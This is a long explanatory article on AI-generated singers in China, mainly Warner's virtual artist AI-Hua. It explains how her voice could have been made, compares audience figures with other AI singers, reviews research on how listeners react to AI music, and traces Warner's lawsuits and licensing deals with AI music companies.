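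With singing voice synthesis, the maker supplies notes and lyrics. A pronunciation dictionary breaks the words into individual sounds, so that "skin" becomes *s*, *k*, a short *i* and *n*. The software then sets the length of each sound, usually starting consonants slightly early so that the vowel lands on the beat, as a trained singer would. It also draws a pitch curve, adding slides between notes and some vibrato. An AI model of a particular voice combines all this into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time, and a program called a vocoder turns the chart into audio.

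Because the score comes first, a human can change nearly anything afterwards. The vocal producer can lengthen the *s*, flatten the vibrato or replace a word, then render the line again. Rap takes more of this work than a ballad, since it has no fixed tune and someone may have to draw the rise and fall of speech by hand. Releases made this way usually credit the voice library as the vocalist, and Chinese ones often separately credit the person who programmed the performance for *tiaojiao*, or "tuning".

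Voice conversion starts with a real performance. A guide singer records the song, and the software separates what the person sang from how the person's voice sounds. One part of the system extracts the words and their timing, another tracks the pitch, and a model trained on a second voice rebuilds the recording with that voice's tone. If the two voices have different ranges, the software shifts every pitch by the same number of semitones, *k*:

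*f*′ = *f* · 2^(*k*/12)

If a man raps at around 150 hertz, raising his voice by seven semitones brings it to about 225 hertz, which is within the usual range of a woman's speaking voice. His timing, emphasis and much of his accent remain. An editor can splice together the best takes and correct the tuning, but changing a word normally means recording the line again.

Listeners may therefore hear two people in a converted vocal, one in the performance and one in the tone. When the tone is that of a particular real person, this is a form of voice cloning, which means training or prompting a model to reproduce that person's voice. Many Chinese listeners first heard voice cloning in 2023, when covers by "AI Stefanie Sun", an imitation of the Singaporean pop star, spread across video sites. There is no settled practice for crediting the guide singer, who may be listed as the vocalist, as a backing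 singer or not at all.

A song generator needs the least from its user, who describes the style and either writes the lyrics or leaves them to the software. A model trained on a very large number of recordings then generates the voice, melody and backing together in compressed form. It does this either piece by piece or by removing noise, much as Kling does with video, and a decoder turns the result into sound. The voice usually isn't any particular person's, so a maker who wants the same singer on a second single has trouble keeping the voice consistent, as Kling's users do with faces.

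Generated songs are harder to edit in detail because they have no underlying score. The user can regenerate a weak section, or use software to split the recording into tracks and then retune the vocal or replace the drums. The credits typically list the user as composer, lyricist and producer, with the character's name in place of a singer's.

Two of the creators whom 音乐先声 interviewed work by generating and selecting, although the article doesn't name their software. SP, who makes Lil Wukong, uses an automated workflow to generate many versions, picks the one that best suits the character and continues from there, applying his own rules for rhyme and style. Wang Yue, who has no training in arrangement or music theory, used to ask AI to analyse the style of a few reference songs and then cut his prompts down. Now he sometimes generates at random until he hears a melody that moves him, then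 decides what the song should be about. The song wouldn't exist without him, but "composer" would overstate his role, because he chose the melody from what the AI generated.

AI-Hua's credits are compatible with any of these methods. Her vocal producer might have programmed a synthetic voice, coached a guide singer or cleaned up a generated track. A maker can also combine methods, for example by generating a song, separating out its vocal, converting that to another voice and tuning the result by hand. The voice would then come from several sources, and anyone's rights in it would depend on details that only the people in the studio know.

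### How Cheng Hailin builds a villager's voice

Cheng Hailin has been more open than Wu Zhiqi about his vocals. His project, 乡野低频 (roughly "Rural Low Frequency"), centers on a character named Shi Mancang, an old man who performs with his three granddaughters. Cheng told 音乐先声 that the ready-made voices on AI music platforms didn't satisfy him. He wanted something more distinctive and more human, so he also uses a model that runs on his own computer.

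He begins with dry vocals, meaning a person's singing without accompaniment, echo or other effects, because a model trained on a finished record would learn the reverb and stray drum hits as part of the voice. He cuts the recordings into slices so that the software can process them more easily and he can discard bad passages, then trains the model on what remains. Then he feeds in a melody, listens and adjusts, over and over.

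The description doesn't make clear whether the melody goes in as notes, which would make this singing voice synthesis, or as a sung recording, which would make it voice conversion. Makers prepare slices of dry vocals for both methods. 音乐先声's account of the process is unusually frank, but it doesn't identify the person whose voice was used to train Shi Mancang's model.

Cheng does much of his work without the model, though a listener told only that the song is "AI music" would have no reason to suspect it. He studied Chinese traditional music and has played in ensembles. He thinks about how brass should combine with a bamboo flute, or whether a dialect and a style of singing belong to the same region. He isn't from the northwest, and he chose the surname Shi after reading about northern Shaanxi, the area he had in mind for the character.

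### Why AI-Hua sings in English

Wu Zhiqi called the contrast between English vocals and period images "aesthetic friction" and told China Daily that it would give AI-Hua a more complex character. The newspaper calls the decision to use English non-negotiable. Some viewers found it arbitrary.

English is also among the easiest languages for this kind of software, because so much recorded speech and singing is available to train it, though Wu Zhiqi hasn't given that as a reason. AI-Hua's English is very weak evidence of who, if anyone, provided her voice, because a model can sing in English with the vocal tone of a Mandarin speaker.

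*SoulX-Singer* (2026), a paper on singing voice synthesis from the month after AI-Hua's debut, includes a test of exactly this. The researchers gave several systems a voice sample in one language and had them sing in another, for instance English from a Mandarin sample. They measured clarity by word error rate, which compares a transcript of the singing with the real lyrics:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the lyrics

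Their system scored 0.110, or 11 errors per 100 words, and kept a close likeness to the original voice. Two earlier systems, TCSinger and Vevosing, scored 0.333 and 0.717. The researchers attribute Vevosing's result to speech habits from the sample carrying over into the new language, much like a foreign accent. Real recordings scored 0.148, slightly worse than the new system, but this doesn't show that the software sings better than people, because human singers may slur a word for effect and confuse the transcription.

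### The trouble with Hakka

Wu Zhiqi has had much more trouble with his planned track in Hakka and Spanish. "AI can't accurately reproduce Hakka," he told China Daily. He had spent more than a month trying to re-create its rhythm using English, and still found it extremely hard.

He didn't explain why he chose English for this, but the sounds of the languages suggest a reason. Many Hakka syllables end abruptly in *p*, *t* or *k*, which gives the language a clipped rhythm. Mandarin has lost these endings, but English has many, as in "cup" and "cut", so a string of short English words might come closer to Hakka's rhythm than Mandarin could. English has no equivalent of Hakka's tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish one word from another. A sung melody partly overrides tones, but rap stays close to speech, so a listener who knows Hakka would probably notice the missing tones at once.

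Hakka poses a different problem for each of the three methods. A song generator receives the lyrics as text, and Hakka and Mandarin share most of their written characters, so a model trained on far more Mandarin than Hakka is likely to use the Mandarin pronunciations. Singing voice synthesis needs a Hakka pronunciation dictionary and a voice model trained to sing the clipped endings. Voice conversion needs a guide singer who speaks Hakka, and even then the software may blur sounds that were rare in its training data.

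*PilotTTS* (2026), a paper on synthetic speech, reports that a model trained on two languages kept producing Mandarin even when its voice sample contained features of a dialect. The researchers used this tendency to generate three Mandarin sentences in each dialect speaker's voice, so they had every voice in both Mandarin and dialect. They then trained the model to speak dialect, giving it a Mandarin sample half the time and a dialect sample the other half, so that it learned to take only the voice from the sample and the dialect from a separate label. This training used about 16,000 hours of dialect speech, more than a director could collect for one song.

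Other researchers make the missing data artificially. *Breeze Taigi* (2026) describes a speech system for Taiwanese Hokkien, another Chinese language very different from Mandarin. Its makers further trained part of an existing speech model on about 10,000 hours of synthetic Hokkien. This method requires a reasonably good source of synthetic speech, and any mistakes in that speech can pass into the new model.

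Recordings of Hakka do exist. *Efficient Dialect-Aware Modeling and Conditioning for Low-Resource Taiwanese Hakka Speech Processing* (2026) uses about 82 hours from 60 speakers of three Taiwanese varieties, a subset the researchers deliberately kept small to imitate a shortage of data. But they were working on speech recognition, and recorded speech doesn't show how to hold a note or rap on the beat. Hakka also varies considerably by region, and Wu Zhiqi hasn't said which variety he wants.

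Singing models can work with much less data if the songs are simple. *Robust Training of Singing Voice Synthesis Using Prior and Posterior Uncertainty* (2025) describes a training method tested on a Japanese collection about a fifth the size of Opencpop, a standard set of Mandarin pop songs that is only around five hours long. The method made the pitch more accurate but the tone of the voice slightly worse. However, the collection consists mainly of children's songs, with repetitive sounds and a narrow range of notes. An hour of Hakka nursery rhymes would prepare a model poorly for AI-Hua's fast verses over electronic dance music.

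The software can weaken accents even in languages it handles well. Wang Xuan, head of composition at the Communication University of China's music school, told the Hong Kong newspaper Wen Wei Po (2026), in *AI歌手驚人滲透華語樂壇*, that virtual singers tend towards an average of good singing. In her view, this removes the cracks, flaws, breath, vibrato and dialect pronunciation that give a voice its history. A producer who knows how these should sound can put some of them back by hand.

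The most direct solution would be to have a Hakka speaker rap the verse and convert the recording to AI-Hua's voice. This would keep most of the rhythm that Wu Zhiqi has been trying to recreate with English words. He hasn't said whether he has tried it. The song would then have a human performer, who would need to be included in the credits.

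## How many people watched, and what do listeners make of AI singers?

AI-Hua's debut video had more than 5 million views by late January 2026, about two weeks after its release, and more than 10 million by mid-February. China Daily reported the second figure without saying who had counted, and Bandwagon and, in June, Music Business Worldwide repeated it. All three reports probably rest on one count supplied by Warner or Wu Zhiqi, because an outsider would have little reason to add up views from several apps.

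The two figures suggest that interest lasted for a while. If the first count was close to 5 million, the video gained about as many views in the following two or three weeks as in its first two weeks, whereas many viral clips fade within days. Warner's announcement and the press coverage that followed may have brought in new viewers. But "more than 5 million" could also mean 7 million, in which case views were already slowing.

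Music Business Worldwide was still using the 10 million figure four months later. Probably nobody had published a new total, since a video this popular rarely stops gaining views.

### What a total "across platforms" adds together

Services count views differently. On Bilibili, a viewer usually picks a video from a page of titles and pictures. In a short-video feed, the app selects and plays the next clip, and the viewer may swipe it away at once. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view of a YouTube Short as soon as the clip begins to play. A total that mixes such services doesn't show how many people stayed for AI-Hua's rap or watched all three minutes.

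Many of her viewers probably came across her by chance. Citing a Chinese industry white paper, Chen (2026) reports in *AI changes the score* that algorithms and short-video platforms account for more than 80 percent of new music discovery. Apps tend to keep recommending clips that people finish, so a high view count is some evidence that viewers liked what they saw, though weaker evidence than the same number of people searching for her by name.

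The view total also counts some people more than once. Someone who sees an excerpt on RedNote, finds the full video on Bilibili and plays it again for a friend could add three views. If each viewer averaged 2.5 views, 10 million views would come from 4 million people. Nobody has published a breakdown by service or said whether the total includes excerpts, copies posted by fans or paid promotion.

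Ten million views over 33 days is about 300,000 a day. For comparison, Kuaishou has 410 million daily users, more than a thousand times as many. Most people in China probably never saw AI-Hua.

But she did very well by the standards of AI music. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, ran a contest for AI songs and virtual singers in 2026. According to 音乐先声, it attracted about 28,000 participants and 1.56 billion plays, or roughly 56,000 plays per participant. AI-Hua's single video had about 180 times that average, and the typical contestant probably had fewer plays than the average, because a few hits usually take a large share.

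### The "999+" on NetEase Cloud Music

China Daily describes the first-day "999+" on NetEase Cloud Music as comments, while other coverage describes it as saves, or users adding the song to their collections. Comments are more likely, because NetEase's app has long shown "999+" beside the comment icon once a song passes 999 comments, and Chinese listeners treat this as a milestone. China Daily's odd phrase "surpassing 999+" also looks as though someone copied the label from a screen.

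The label is the same whether there are 1,000 comments or several thousand, so it only shows a minimum. A thousand comments in a day is a lively start for a new performer, though NetEase's users are known for commenting a lot.

Press coverage doesn't give a current stream count for the song on NetEase, Spotify, Apple Music or YouTube. This is the most important gap in the audience figures, because a high number of audio streams would suggest that people want to hear the song by itself, whereas they might watch the video only for its fights and scenery.

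### No second song yet

Warner promised multilingual songs, but no later AI-Hua release in any language had attracted public notice by early December 2026, almost eleven months after her debut. Music Business Worldwide's June article on Warner's virtual artists names only her first single. In September, 音乐先声 listed her among the AI singers becoming known to the general public in China, but it didn't mention any new work either. Warner could have quietly released a track on a streaming service, but a major international campaign would have been hard to miss.

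The delay is understandable given how slowly Wu Zhiqi works and how badly the Hakka track was going, but it may still hurt AI-Hua. Li Qiangjun, joint general manager of the Chinese company iFlytek Music, told Wen Wei Po that the hardest part of running an original virtual character is making audiences believe that it has experiences of its own and keeps growing. With only one song to go on, audiences can see very little growth in AI-Hua.

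### How her audience compares with those of other AI singers

Yuri (尤栗) is probably AI-Hua's closest rival. Zhao Hanqing, founder of the studio AI.Talk, introduced her in June 2025 with the song "SURREAL". By October 2026, the song had more than 11 million streams and Yuri had nearly 800,000 social media followers, according to China Daily.

Those streams may include video views. The usual Chinese term, *bofangliang*, covers both plays of a song and views of a video, and Wen Wei Po uses it for the single and its music video. If the 11 million does include video views, AI-Hua's debut reached almost the same number in five weeks as Yuri's had after sixteen months. If it counts only audio, the two figures aren't comparable.

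Yuri has done more to keep her audience. She has released at least one more music video, for "追光" ("Chasing Light"), and has worked with game, technology and fashion brands. Her followers have also asked to see more of her, which suggests more interest than letting a clip play. The press has not reported a comparable follower count for AI-Hua.

On 11 September 2026 Yuri gave a concert in Shanghai, which China Daily calls her first live performance before an in-person audience. She talked with the audience and sang both alone and with a children's choir, traditional folk musicians and the Chinese indie folk duo The Landlord's Cat. Zhao said Yuri surprised the production team by generating many of the conversations and designs for the performance herself. By contrast, Wu Zhiqi chose every one of AI-Hua's poses.

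China Daily reports that thousands came to see Yuri, but the concert was part of an art festival at a technology conference, and the human performers may have attracted some of the crowd. The newspaper doesn't give ticket sales, so it is hard to tell how many people would pay to see Yuri by herself.

Datouzhen (大头针, "pin") has a much larger audience and no visual character. The account posts covers of familiar songs, such as "蓝天" and "泪海", in a smoky AI voice with strong high notes. Wen Wei Po reports more than 500 million plays across all services and more than 1.3 million Douyin followers. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, credited Datouzhen with more than 26 million listeners in August 2026, when the singer appeared at a national AI gala. Datouzhen sang a duet there with Wu Tong, a human singer who also plays the *sheng*, a Chinese mouth organ.

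Datouzhen's success shows that an AI singer can find listeners without a face or a story. But Datouzhen had a big advantage over AI-Hua because audiences already loved many of the songs. Li thinks accounts that rely on copied vocal tones and old songs have limited room to grow. However, 500 million plays is already a lot, and Li has a commercial reason to prefer virtual singers with full characters because his company works with them.

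VioletZero (薇尔) is a character with more than ten original singles and over a hundred covers. Her songs have more than 100 million plays in total, an average of under a million each. AI-Hua's video has at least ten times as many views as that average, although views and plays may not measure the same thing.

| Performer | Views or streams | Followers | Other measures | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
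| AI-Hua | Over 10 million video views, one song | Not reported | At least 1,000 NetEase comments on the first day | Feb. 2026 |
| Yuri | Over 11 million streams of "SURREAL" | Nearly 800,000 on social media | Thousands at a concert in September | Oct. 2026 |
| Datouzhen | Over 500 million plays, all songs | Over 1.3 million on Douyin | Over 26 million listeners in August | Dec. 2026 |
| VioletZero | Over 100 million plays, all songs | Not reported | Over 4 million likes on Douyin | Dec. 2026 |
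| Xania Monet | Not reported | Over 150,000 on Instagram | Billboard radio chart | Late 2025 |

Xania Monet is an American AI singer created by Telisha Nikki Jones, a poet from Mississippi. Jones grew up around choirs but didn't think her voice was good enough for a singing career. She writes the lyrics herself, then gives them to Suno with detailed instructions about the tempo, instruments and type of voice. According to CNN, as quoted by the Chinese portal NetEase, Monet was the first known AI artist to reach a Billboard radio chart. 高瑜, writing for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, identifies the chart as Adult R&B Airplay and the song as "How Was I Supposed to Know", and reports that Monet got a record deal worth about $3 million.

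"Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an AI country act, reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in November 2025. Many headlines overstated this feat, because the chart counts paid downloads, which few people still buy, and about 3,000 in a week were reportedly enough for first place. Monet's chart measures how often radio stations play a song, so it depends on what programmers choose and only indirectly on what listeners want.

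A record company might still learn more from a few thousand paid downloads than from millions of views, because each buyer chose to spend money. VioletZero's team leader, who goes by Doudou, told Wen Wei Po that AI singers had shown that people were willing to listen, but not yet that people would keep paying.

### What viewers liked about AI-Hua, and what they didn't

China Daily quotes two viewers. One wrote, "Finally, a virtual artist with character — not the usual cyborg pop doll," and felt that AI-Hua had a story behind her. The other loved the visuals but found the English vocals "random" and wondered whether an original Chinese song would have meant more.

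The newspaper doesn't name either viewer or say how it selected the comments, so the comments don't show which opinion was more common. The two viewers agree about the images but disagree about whether the English adds anything. Wu Zhiqi's idea of friction only partly answers the complaint, because a viewer can understand that the director intended the clash between a wuxia heroine and English rap and still think the two have nothing to do with each other. A story that explained why the heroine speaks English might have helped.

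Da Dong of Taihe Music told 王 that he was impressed enough to look forward to the director's next work. Zhuang Hesen, a sound artist who also works for an audio equipment company, was more doubtful about AI singing in general. He told 王 that it can seem fresh at first, but listeners gradually notice the lack of human warmth. He thinks people who like a singer or songwriter are really drawn to the person and the qualities that person brings to the work.

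Zhuang was talking mainly about AI covers, where listeners can compare the copy with a real singer. AI-Hua has no human original, and her audience could become attached to the character instead, as readers do with people in novels. Something like this has already happened with another Chinese AI project. Cheng Hailin released "莫忙", a song by his villager character Shi Mancang, without promotion. When it caught on, many listeners began using Shi Mancang's face as their profile picture and posting comments in character, according to 音乐先声. The requests for Wu Zhiqi to expand AI-Hua's world are a milder sign of the same interest.

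### Is AI singing too perfect?

Wang Xuan, the head of composition mentioned earlier, calls this averaged singing "perfect mediocrity" (完美的平庸). She doesn't reject the technology and likes that it can produce voices no human body could, including imaginary cross-species ones. But she regards flawlessness, the main selling point of AI singers, as their worst weakness.

The charge of mediocrity has a reasonable technical basis. A model trained on thousands of singers learns which pitch, timing and tone are most likely at each moment, so it is unlikely to make a choice that only one singer would make. But a maker can avoid an average voice by training a model on one unusual voice, as Cheng did, or by generating until something strange comes out. Datouzhen's popular voice is rough, though the roughness may itself be fairly standard in generated voices.

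Wang Xuan didn't mention AI-Hua in her remarks to Wen Wei Po. AI-Hua's vocal producer edited her voice extensively, which could have made it more distinctive or only tidier. Da Dong's praise for her rap delivery suggests at least one experienced listener didn't find it bland.

Weiwei, a music fan whom Wen Wei Po interviewed, shares Wang Xuan's dislike of tidiness. She is also moved by songs that carry someone's experience and emotions, which she connects with her own life. She finds that connection hard to feel with AI, even when it sings beautifully. Adding breaths and cracks to the voice wouldn't satisfy her, because they wouldn't come from anyone's experience.

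Doudou replied to the newspaper that a voice is only sound waves, and that people write the emotion into the melody and lyrics while AI merely carries it to the listener. VioletZero's comment section is sharply divided. Some listeners insist that AI singing has no feeling, while others find their own emotions in the songs. Doudou is also frustrated that people dismiss work with a large human contribution as "one-click AI generation".

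Her argument explains why a synthetic voice can move people. Listeners cry at instrumental music, and many have loved Hatsune Miku's songs for years. But it leaves out what a singer adds. Two people can sing the same melody and words, and only one of them may move the audience. Most of VioletZero's catalogue also consists of covers, so her team's contribution to those songs must lie largely in the arrangement and the performance that critics find empty.

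### Can listeners tell, and does the label matter?

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries for Deezer, a French streaming service. Respondents heard three tracks, two of them AI-generated, and had to say which were which. Deezer announced that 97 percent couldn't tell the difference. Many news reports covered the result, including DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025).

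The survey is good evidence that AI music can fool most people, but it doesn't show that any given AI song would fool 97 percent of them. Respondents apparently passed only if they judged all three tracks correctly. Random guessing would achieve that 12.5 percent of the time, yet only 3 percent of respondents passed. People don't normally do so much worse than chance unless something misleads them in the same direction, such as an AI track with a very natural voice. With only three tracks, one such recording could decide the outcome.

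Figueiredo, Martinelli, Sousa and colleagues (2025) used many more songs in *Echoes of Humanity*. Their listeners heard pairs containing one human-made song and one that an ordinary user had made with Suno, and tried to pick out the AI song. When the researchers paired songs at random, listeners were right about half the time, no better than guessing. When the two songs were similar, listeners were right about two-thirds of the time, probably because differences in genre and mood no longer distracted them from the sound itself. In their written explanations, many listeners mentioned the vocals and technical flaws.

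Neither test is of much use for judging AI-Hua's reception, because her audience doesn't have to guess whether she is AI. Her name contains the letters "AI", and Warner announced her as a virtual singer. The more relevant question is whether people enjoy a song less when they know AI helped make it.

Shank, Stefanik, Stuhlsatz and colleagues (2023) tested this in the three studies of *AI Composer Bias*. In the first, participants rated electronic and classical excerpts and guessed whether a person or an AI had composed each one. They gave lower ratings to the music they attributed to AI. This result alone doesn't prove that the belief lowered the ratings, since people may assume that AI composed the music they dislike.

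The researchers therefore told participants who the composer was in the other two studies. This made no detectable difference to how much participants liked electronic music. But they liked human-sounding classical excerpts less when they believed an AI had composed them.

This may help AI-Hua, because her backing track is largely electronic and listeners already expect machines in that style. The traditional Chinese instruments could have the opposite effect. But the studies used short excerpts with a label about the composer, so their results may not apply to a singer with a face, a costume and a backstory. An attractive character might make viewers forget the label, or a generated face might remind them of it throughout the song.

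Researchers could fairly easily test whether knowing that the singer is AI-generated lowers people's ratings of AI-Hua's song, and whether the video weakens or strengthens that effect. They could play the song to some people with the video and to others without it, and tell half of each group that the performer was AI-generated. The other half would need to be people unfamiliar with AI-Hua, who would probably be easier to find outside China.

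Attitudes to AI in music have recently become less favourable, according to the entertainment data company Luminate. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that Luminate's figure for net interest in the use of AI in making music fell from −13 percent in May 2025 to −20 percent in November. Net interest is roughly the share of people who are interested minus the share who aren't. The decline was especially notable among Gen Z and Gen Alpha, people born since the late 1990s.

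These are the listeners Warner had in mind when it spoke of "global youth culture", but their answers don't necessarily predict what they will watch. In the Deezer survey, about two-thirds of respondents said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, while 45 percent of streaming users wanted a way to filter it out. Curiosity alone could account for many of the views of AI-Hua's first video, but it would explain far fewer views of a second or third.

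## What do Warner and Kling gain from an AI singer?

Curious viewers alone are worth little to a company of Warner's size. Warner Music Group took in $7.437 billion in the year to 30 September 2026, as Boles (2026) reports in *YouTube paid Warner Music about $1bn in fiscal 2026*. If each of the 10 million views of AI-Hua's video had earned Warner one US cent, which would be generous for online video, the total would be $100,000, about what the company takes in every seven minutes.

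Warner's recent growth has causes other than AI-Hua. Its quarterly revenue passed $2 billion for the first time in the quarter to September, according to Lind (2026) in *The Biz*, and Proactive's *Warner Music revenue hits record as annual adjusted earnings rise 22%* (2026) credits the year's higher profits to subscription streaming and cost savings. Any benefit from AI-Hua is mostly still to come. Warner might earn money from her as a character, or use her to learn about a technology whose makers it was suing until seven weeks before her debut.

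### From lawsuits to licences

Robert Kyncl became chief executive of Warner Music Group in January 2023, after 12 years at YouTube. According to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok, indie tracks, AI and tech-driven efficiencies*, he warned on his first call with investors that AI companies might copy existing recordings without permission and that generated songs might dilute or replace the work of artists and songwriters. He also wanted the industry to start working closely with those companies so that they would protect copyright.

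王 writes that Warner resisted AI music on copyright grounds in April 2023, when covers by "AI Stefanie Sun" took off. But HITS Daily Double's *KYNCL ON AI* quotes Kyncl telling investors in August that Warner was "deeply engaged" with the makers of generative AI. Warner objected to AI companies using music without a licence, not to the technology itself, and it signed Noonoouri a month after Kyncl's remarks.

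Kyncl set out the policy in April 2024, when he asked a US Senate subcommittee for a law against unauthorized digital copies of people. In *Written Remarks for the Record*, Kyncl (2024) wrote that AI companies should have to get a person's consent to use their name, likeness or voice, and pay for it under a freely negotiated licence. They should also label and watermark what their models generate, and keep public records of their training material that are detailed enough for people to enforce their rights. Warner was already using AI with permission, for example to recreate the French singer Édith Piaf's voice in collaboration with her estate.

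Two months later, the record companies sued Suno in Boston and Udio, a rival song generator, in New York. Warner Records was among the plaintiffs, according to ABC News' *Music record labels sue AI song-generators Suno and Udio for copyright infringement*. SiliconANGLE's *Warner Music inks Suno deal amid cooling tensions over AI-generated music* (2025), which covered the end of the dispute with Suno, noted that the labels had alleged infringement on an "almost unimaginable scale".

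Warner settled both cases within a week in November 2025. It announced the Udio agreement on 19 November (Warner Music Group, 2025). Udio promised a subscription service trained on licensed music, where users could make remixes, covers and new songs with the voices and compositions of artists who chose to take part. An hour before the Udio announcement, Warner had announced a partnership with another AI company, Stability AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*.

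The Suno deal followed on 25 November. Warner Music Group (2025) announced that Suno would replace its models with licensed ones, stop free users from downloading songs and cap downloads for paying subscribers. The download limits matter to a record company because a song that stays inside Suno can't easily compete with the company's artists on Spotify. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert-listings service, from Warner.

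Suno launched its v6 models on 9 September 2026 and retired the old ones the same day. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026), Suno trained v6 from scratch, without data from Universal or Sony. Both companies are still suing Suno over the earlier models, and Suno has admitted in that case that it took audio from YouTube as training data.

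Kyncl told his staff that Warner's artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's more than 2 million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, declined to disclose the financial terms. Suno's annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million by February. If Suno paid half of that to rights holders and Warner received a third of the payments (both shares are invented for this example), Warner would get $50 million a year, or about 0.7 percent of its revenue. For now, even a very favourable deal would bring in only a few percent of Warner's revenue.

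Axios treats the settlements as proof of the record companies' legal leverage. The settlements also benefited Suno, which investors valued at $2.45 billion shortly before the Warner deal and $5.4 billion the following June.

The announcement promises artists and songwriters control over the use of their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI songs. It doesn't mention any similar control over whether Suno may train on their recordings. An artist could therefore refuse to let fans imitate her voice and still not know whether her albums were used to train the model.

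Warner has continued to pursue companies that don't have licences, and in August 2026 it and Sony sued the AI company Anthropic. In June 2026, Warner agreed to buy Sureel AI, which it hopes will help rights holders get credit and payment when AI companies use their work, according to RTTNews' *Warner Music Group To Buy Sureel AI*.

AI-Hua partly fits this policy, because Warner doesn't present her as an imitation of any living singer. However, nobody has disclosed whose recordings trained her voice, so she fits Kyncl's demand for training records less well. He was addressing AI developers, but a label that releases AI music could ask its suppliers for the same information and publish it.

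### A singer who never gets tired

Multilingual songs came first in Warner's plans for AI-Hua. An AI singer doesn't have to learn a language. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Kling can generate speech and matching lip movements in Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean and Spanish, so a label could in principle adapt one video for several markets. But someone still has to write lyrics that work in each language, which is especially hard in rap because the rhymes are lost in translation. Hakka isn't on Sacra's list, and Wu Zhiqi has already found that an unsupported language can take a lot of work.

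AI-Hua may not need many translations to reach listeners abroad. Chen reports that Chinese music is increasingly reaching foreign listeners through its cultural identity, citing the soundtrack of the game *Black Myth: Wukong*. If that also holds for AI-Hua, her white suit and tiger claws could attract more foreign listeners than a verse in Spanish would.

Warner has a good reason to want foreign listeners, because a popular song may earn much less per listener in China than in the United States. China became the world's fourth-largest recorded-music market in 2025, with revenue up 20.1 percent, but its revenue per user is still far below that of mature markets.

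A virtual artist also doesn't lose her voice or need to schedule studio time. Wang Xuan of the Communication University of China told Wen Wei Po that AI can quickly produce many versions of a vocal, with no variation in the singer's condition. But AI-Hua's output still depends on how much time Wu Zhiqi has, and many human singers have released more songs than she has in the past eleven months.

Touring is also a source of income, but AI-Hua exists only as finished clips. A concert would require new footage, a stage show and probably human musicians, like those who joined Yuri in Shanghai.

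The promise of a singer without personal scandals is especially attractive in China, where fans say that a disgraced star's "house has collapsed" (塌房, *tafang*) and brands often drop such stars overnight. AI-Hua can't commit personal misconduct, but the people who make and manage a character can still cause a scandal. Capitol Records, a Universal label, signed the virtual rapper FN Meka in August 2022 and dropped him the same month, after critics accused his creators of using racist stereotypes.

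With an AI singer, a company also risks discovering after a hit that someone trained the voice on a real singer without permission. Gou Bocheng, a lawyer, told Wen Wei Po that selling songs made this way violates the singer's rights. Warner can reduce that risk by finding out exactly how Wu Zhiqi's team made the voice, and may well have done so privately.

### What AI singers actually earn

Wen Wei Po describes three sources of income for AI singers but gives no amounts for any performer. The first is money from platforms, such as a share of membership fees and bonuses for plays. This can sustain accounts like Datouzhen because they publish often and cost very little to run. The second is advertising. Yuri's "SURREAL" won her a sponsorship from a well-known outdoor brand, and her creator says several leading brands have since proposed deals.

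The third source of income is licensing the character, together with payments for promoting music. The newspaper's example is VioletZero, but her team leader, Doudou, said their income came mainly from platform bonuses and music promotion, and didn't mention any from licensing the character. Makers of headphones and instruments had offered the team advertising work, but it was being selective because it wanted to concentrate on the songs. VioletZero is therefore weak evidence that a character earns money in many ways, especially since she is already popular.

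Lil Wukong has a broader mix of income. His creator, SP, told 音乐先声 that he earned money from music rights, platform payments and commercial partnerships. He attributed this partly to his earlier work as a producer and his experience with artist management, and said that a creator also has to understand promotion and distribution. A record company has that background, which most people who make AI singers lack, so Wu Zhiqi may gain more from Warner than Warner gains from him, at least at first.

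Streaming income from AI songs is less secure than it looks. According to 王, AI songs earn nothing on Tencent Music's services if their makers upload them through the ordinary channels for independent musicians. To earn money, makers have to use a separate channel called Qimingxing, where they can pay a fee to release a song exclusively on Tencent's services and qualify for play-based bonuses rather than royalties. NetEase Cloud Music also has a separate bonus scheme for AI songs.

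These rules may not affect AI-Hua. Warner, a large supplier, probably negotiates its own terms, and her song might not count as AI music because people are credited with writing and arranging it. But a streaming service that can pay independent AI musicians under different rules could ask record companies for different terms too.

The most impressive financial claim about the business is that gross margins in AI music can reach 70 percent. Wen Wei Po attributes it only to "industry data". Gross margin is the part of revenue left after direct costs:

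gross margin = (revenue − direct costs) / revenue

Ailee's creator spends roughly 10,000 yuan on each work, so a 70 percent margin would require about 33,000 yuan in revenue per work. Some works probably earn that much, but many others must lose money. The 70 percent figure might also include software companies, whose costs differ greatly from those of a singer's team. Such figures usually leave out general marketing and management, which are a large part of building a character. The figure has no named source or list of the companies included, so it is not a useful guide to what AI-Hua could earn.

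### Why Warner then turned to human performers

On 12 June 2026, five months after AI-Hua's debut, Warner Music China announced a partnership with Dream Maker, the agency whose virtual artists have human performers behind them. Music Business Worldwide reported that Warner would plan, produce, distribute and market their music, as well as manage talent and support live performances. Warner's human singers will be able to appear on the characters' songs. The report gives no financial terms.

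Dream Maker says the more than 3,000 virtual singers it has developed have a combined total of over 10 billion video views, an average of about 3.3 million each. AI-Hua attracted three times that average with one video. A few stars probably account for most of the agency's views, while hardly anyone watches a great many of the other characters, and some of the 3,000 may no longer perform. The agency says KONG ranks first among virtual performers on Douyin for both the audience and the revenue of a single livestream. The other leading names are DL. Ji and DL. L9.

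A Dream Maker artist makes money differently from AI-Hua. Once Wu Zhiqi has finished a video, it can play millions of times without further work, but it can't respond to viewers. Motion capture lets the person playing KONG thank a viewer by name during a livestream, and viewers may pay for that attention. However, characters streaming at the same time each need their own performer.

This suits "super-fans", who Chen reports spend far more than average listeners and want experiences as well as songs. Li Qiangjun of iFlytek Music told Wen Wei Po that algorithms cannot easily reproduce the bond that forms when fans and an artist grow together. A human behind a digital figure can offer much of that bond, even if the fans never learn the person's name.

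Human performers also bring back some of the problems that virtual artists are supposed to remove. In 2022, fans of the Chinese virtual group A-SOUL turned against its managers over claims that the woman who played Carol, one of its members, was overworked and badly paid.

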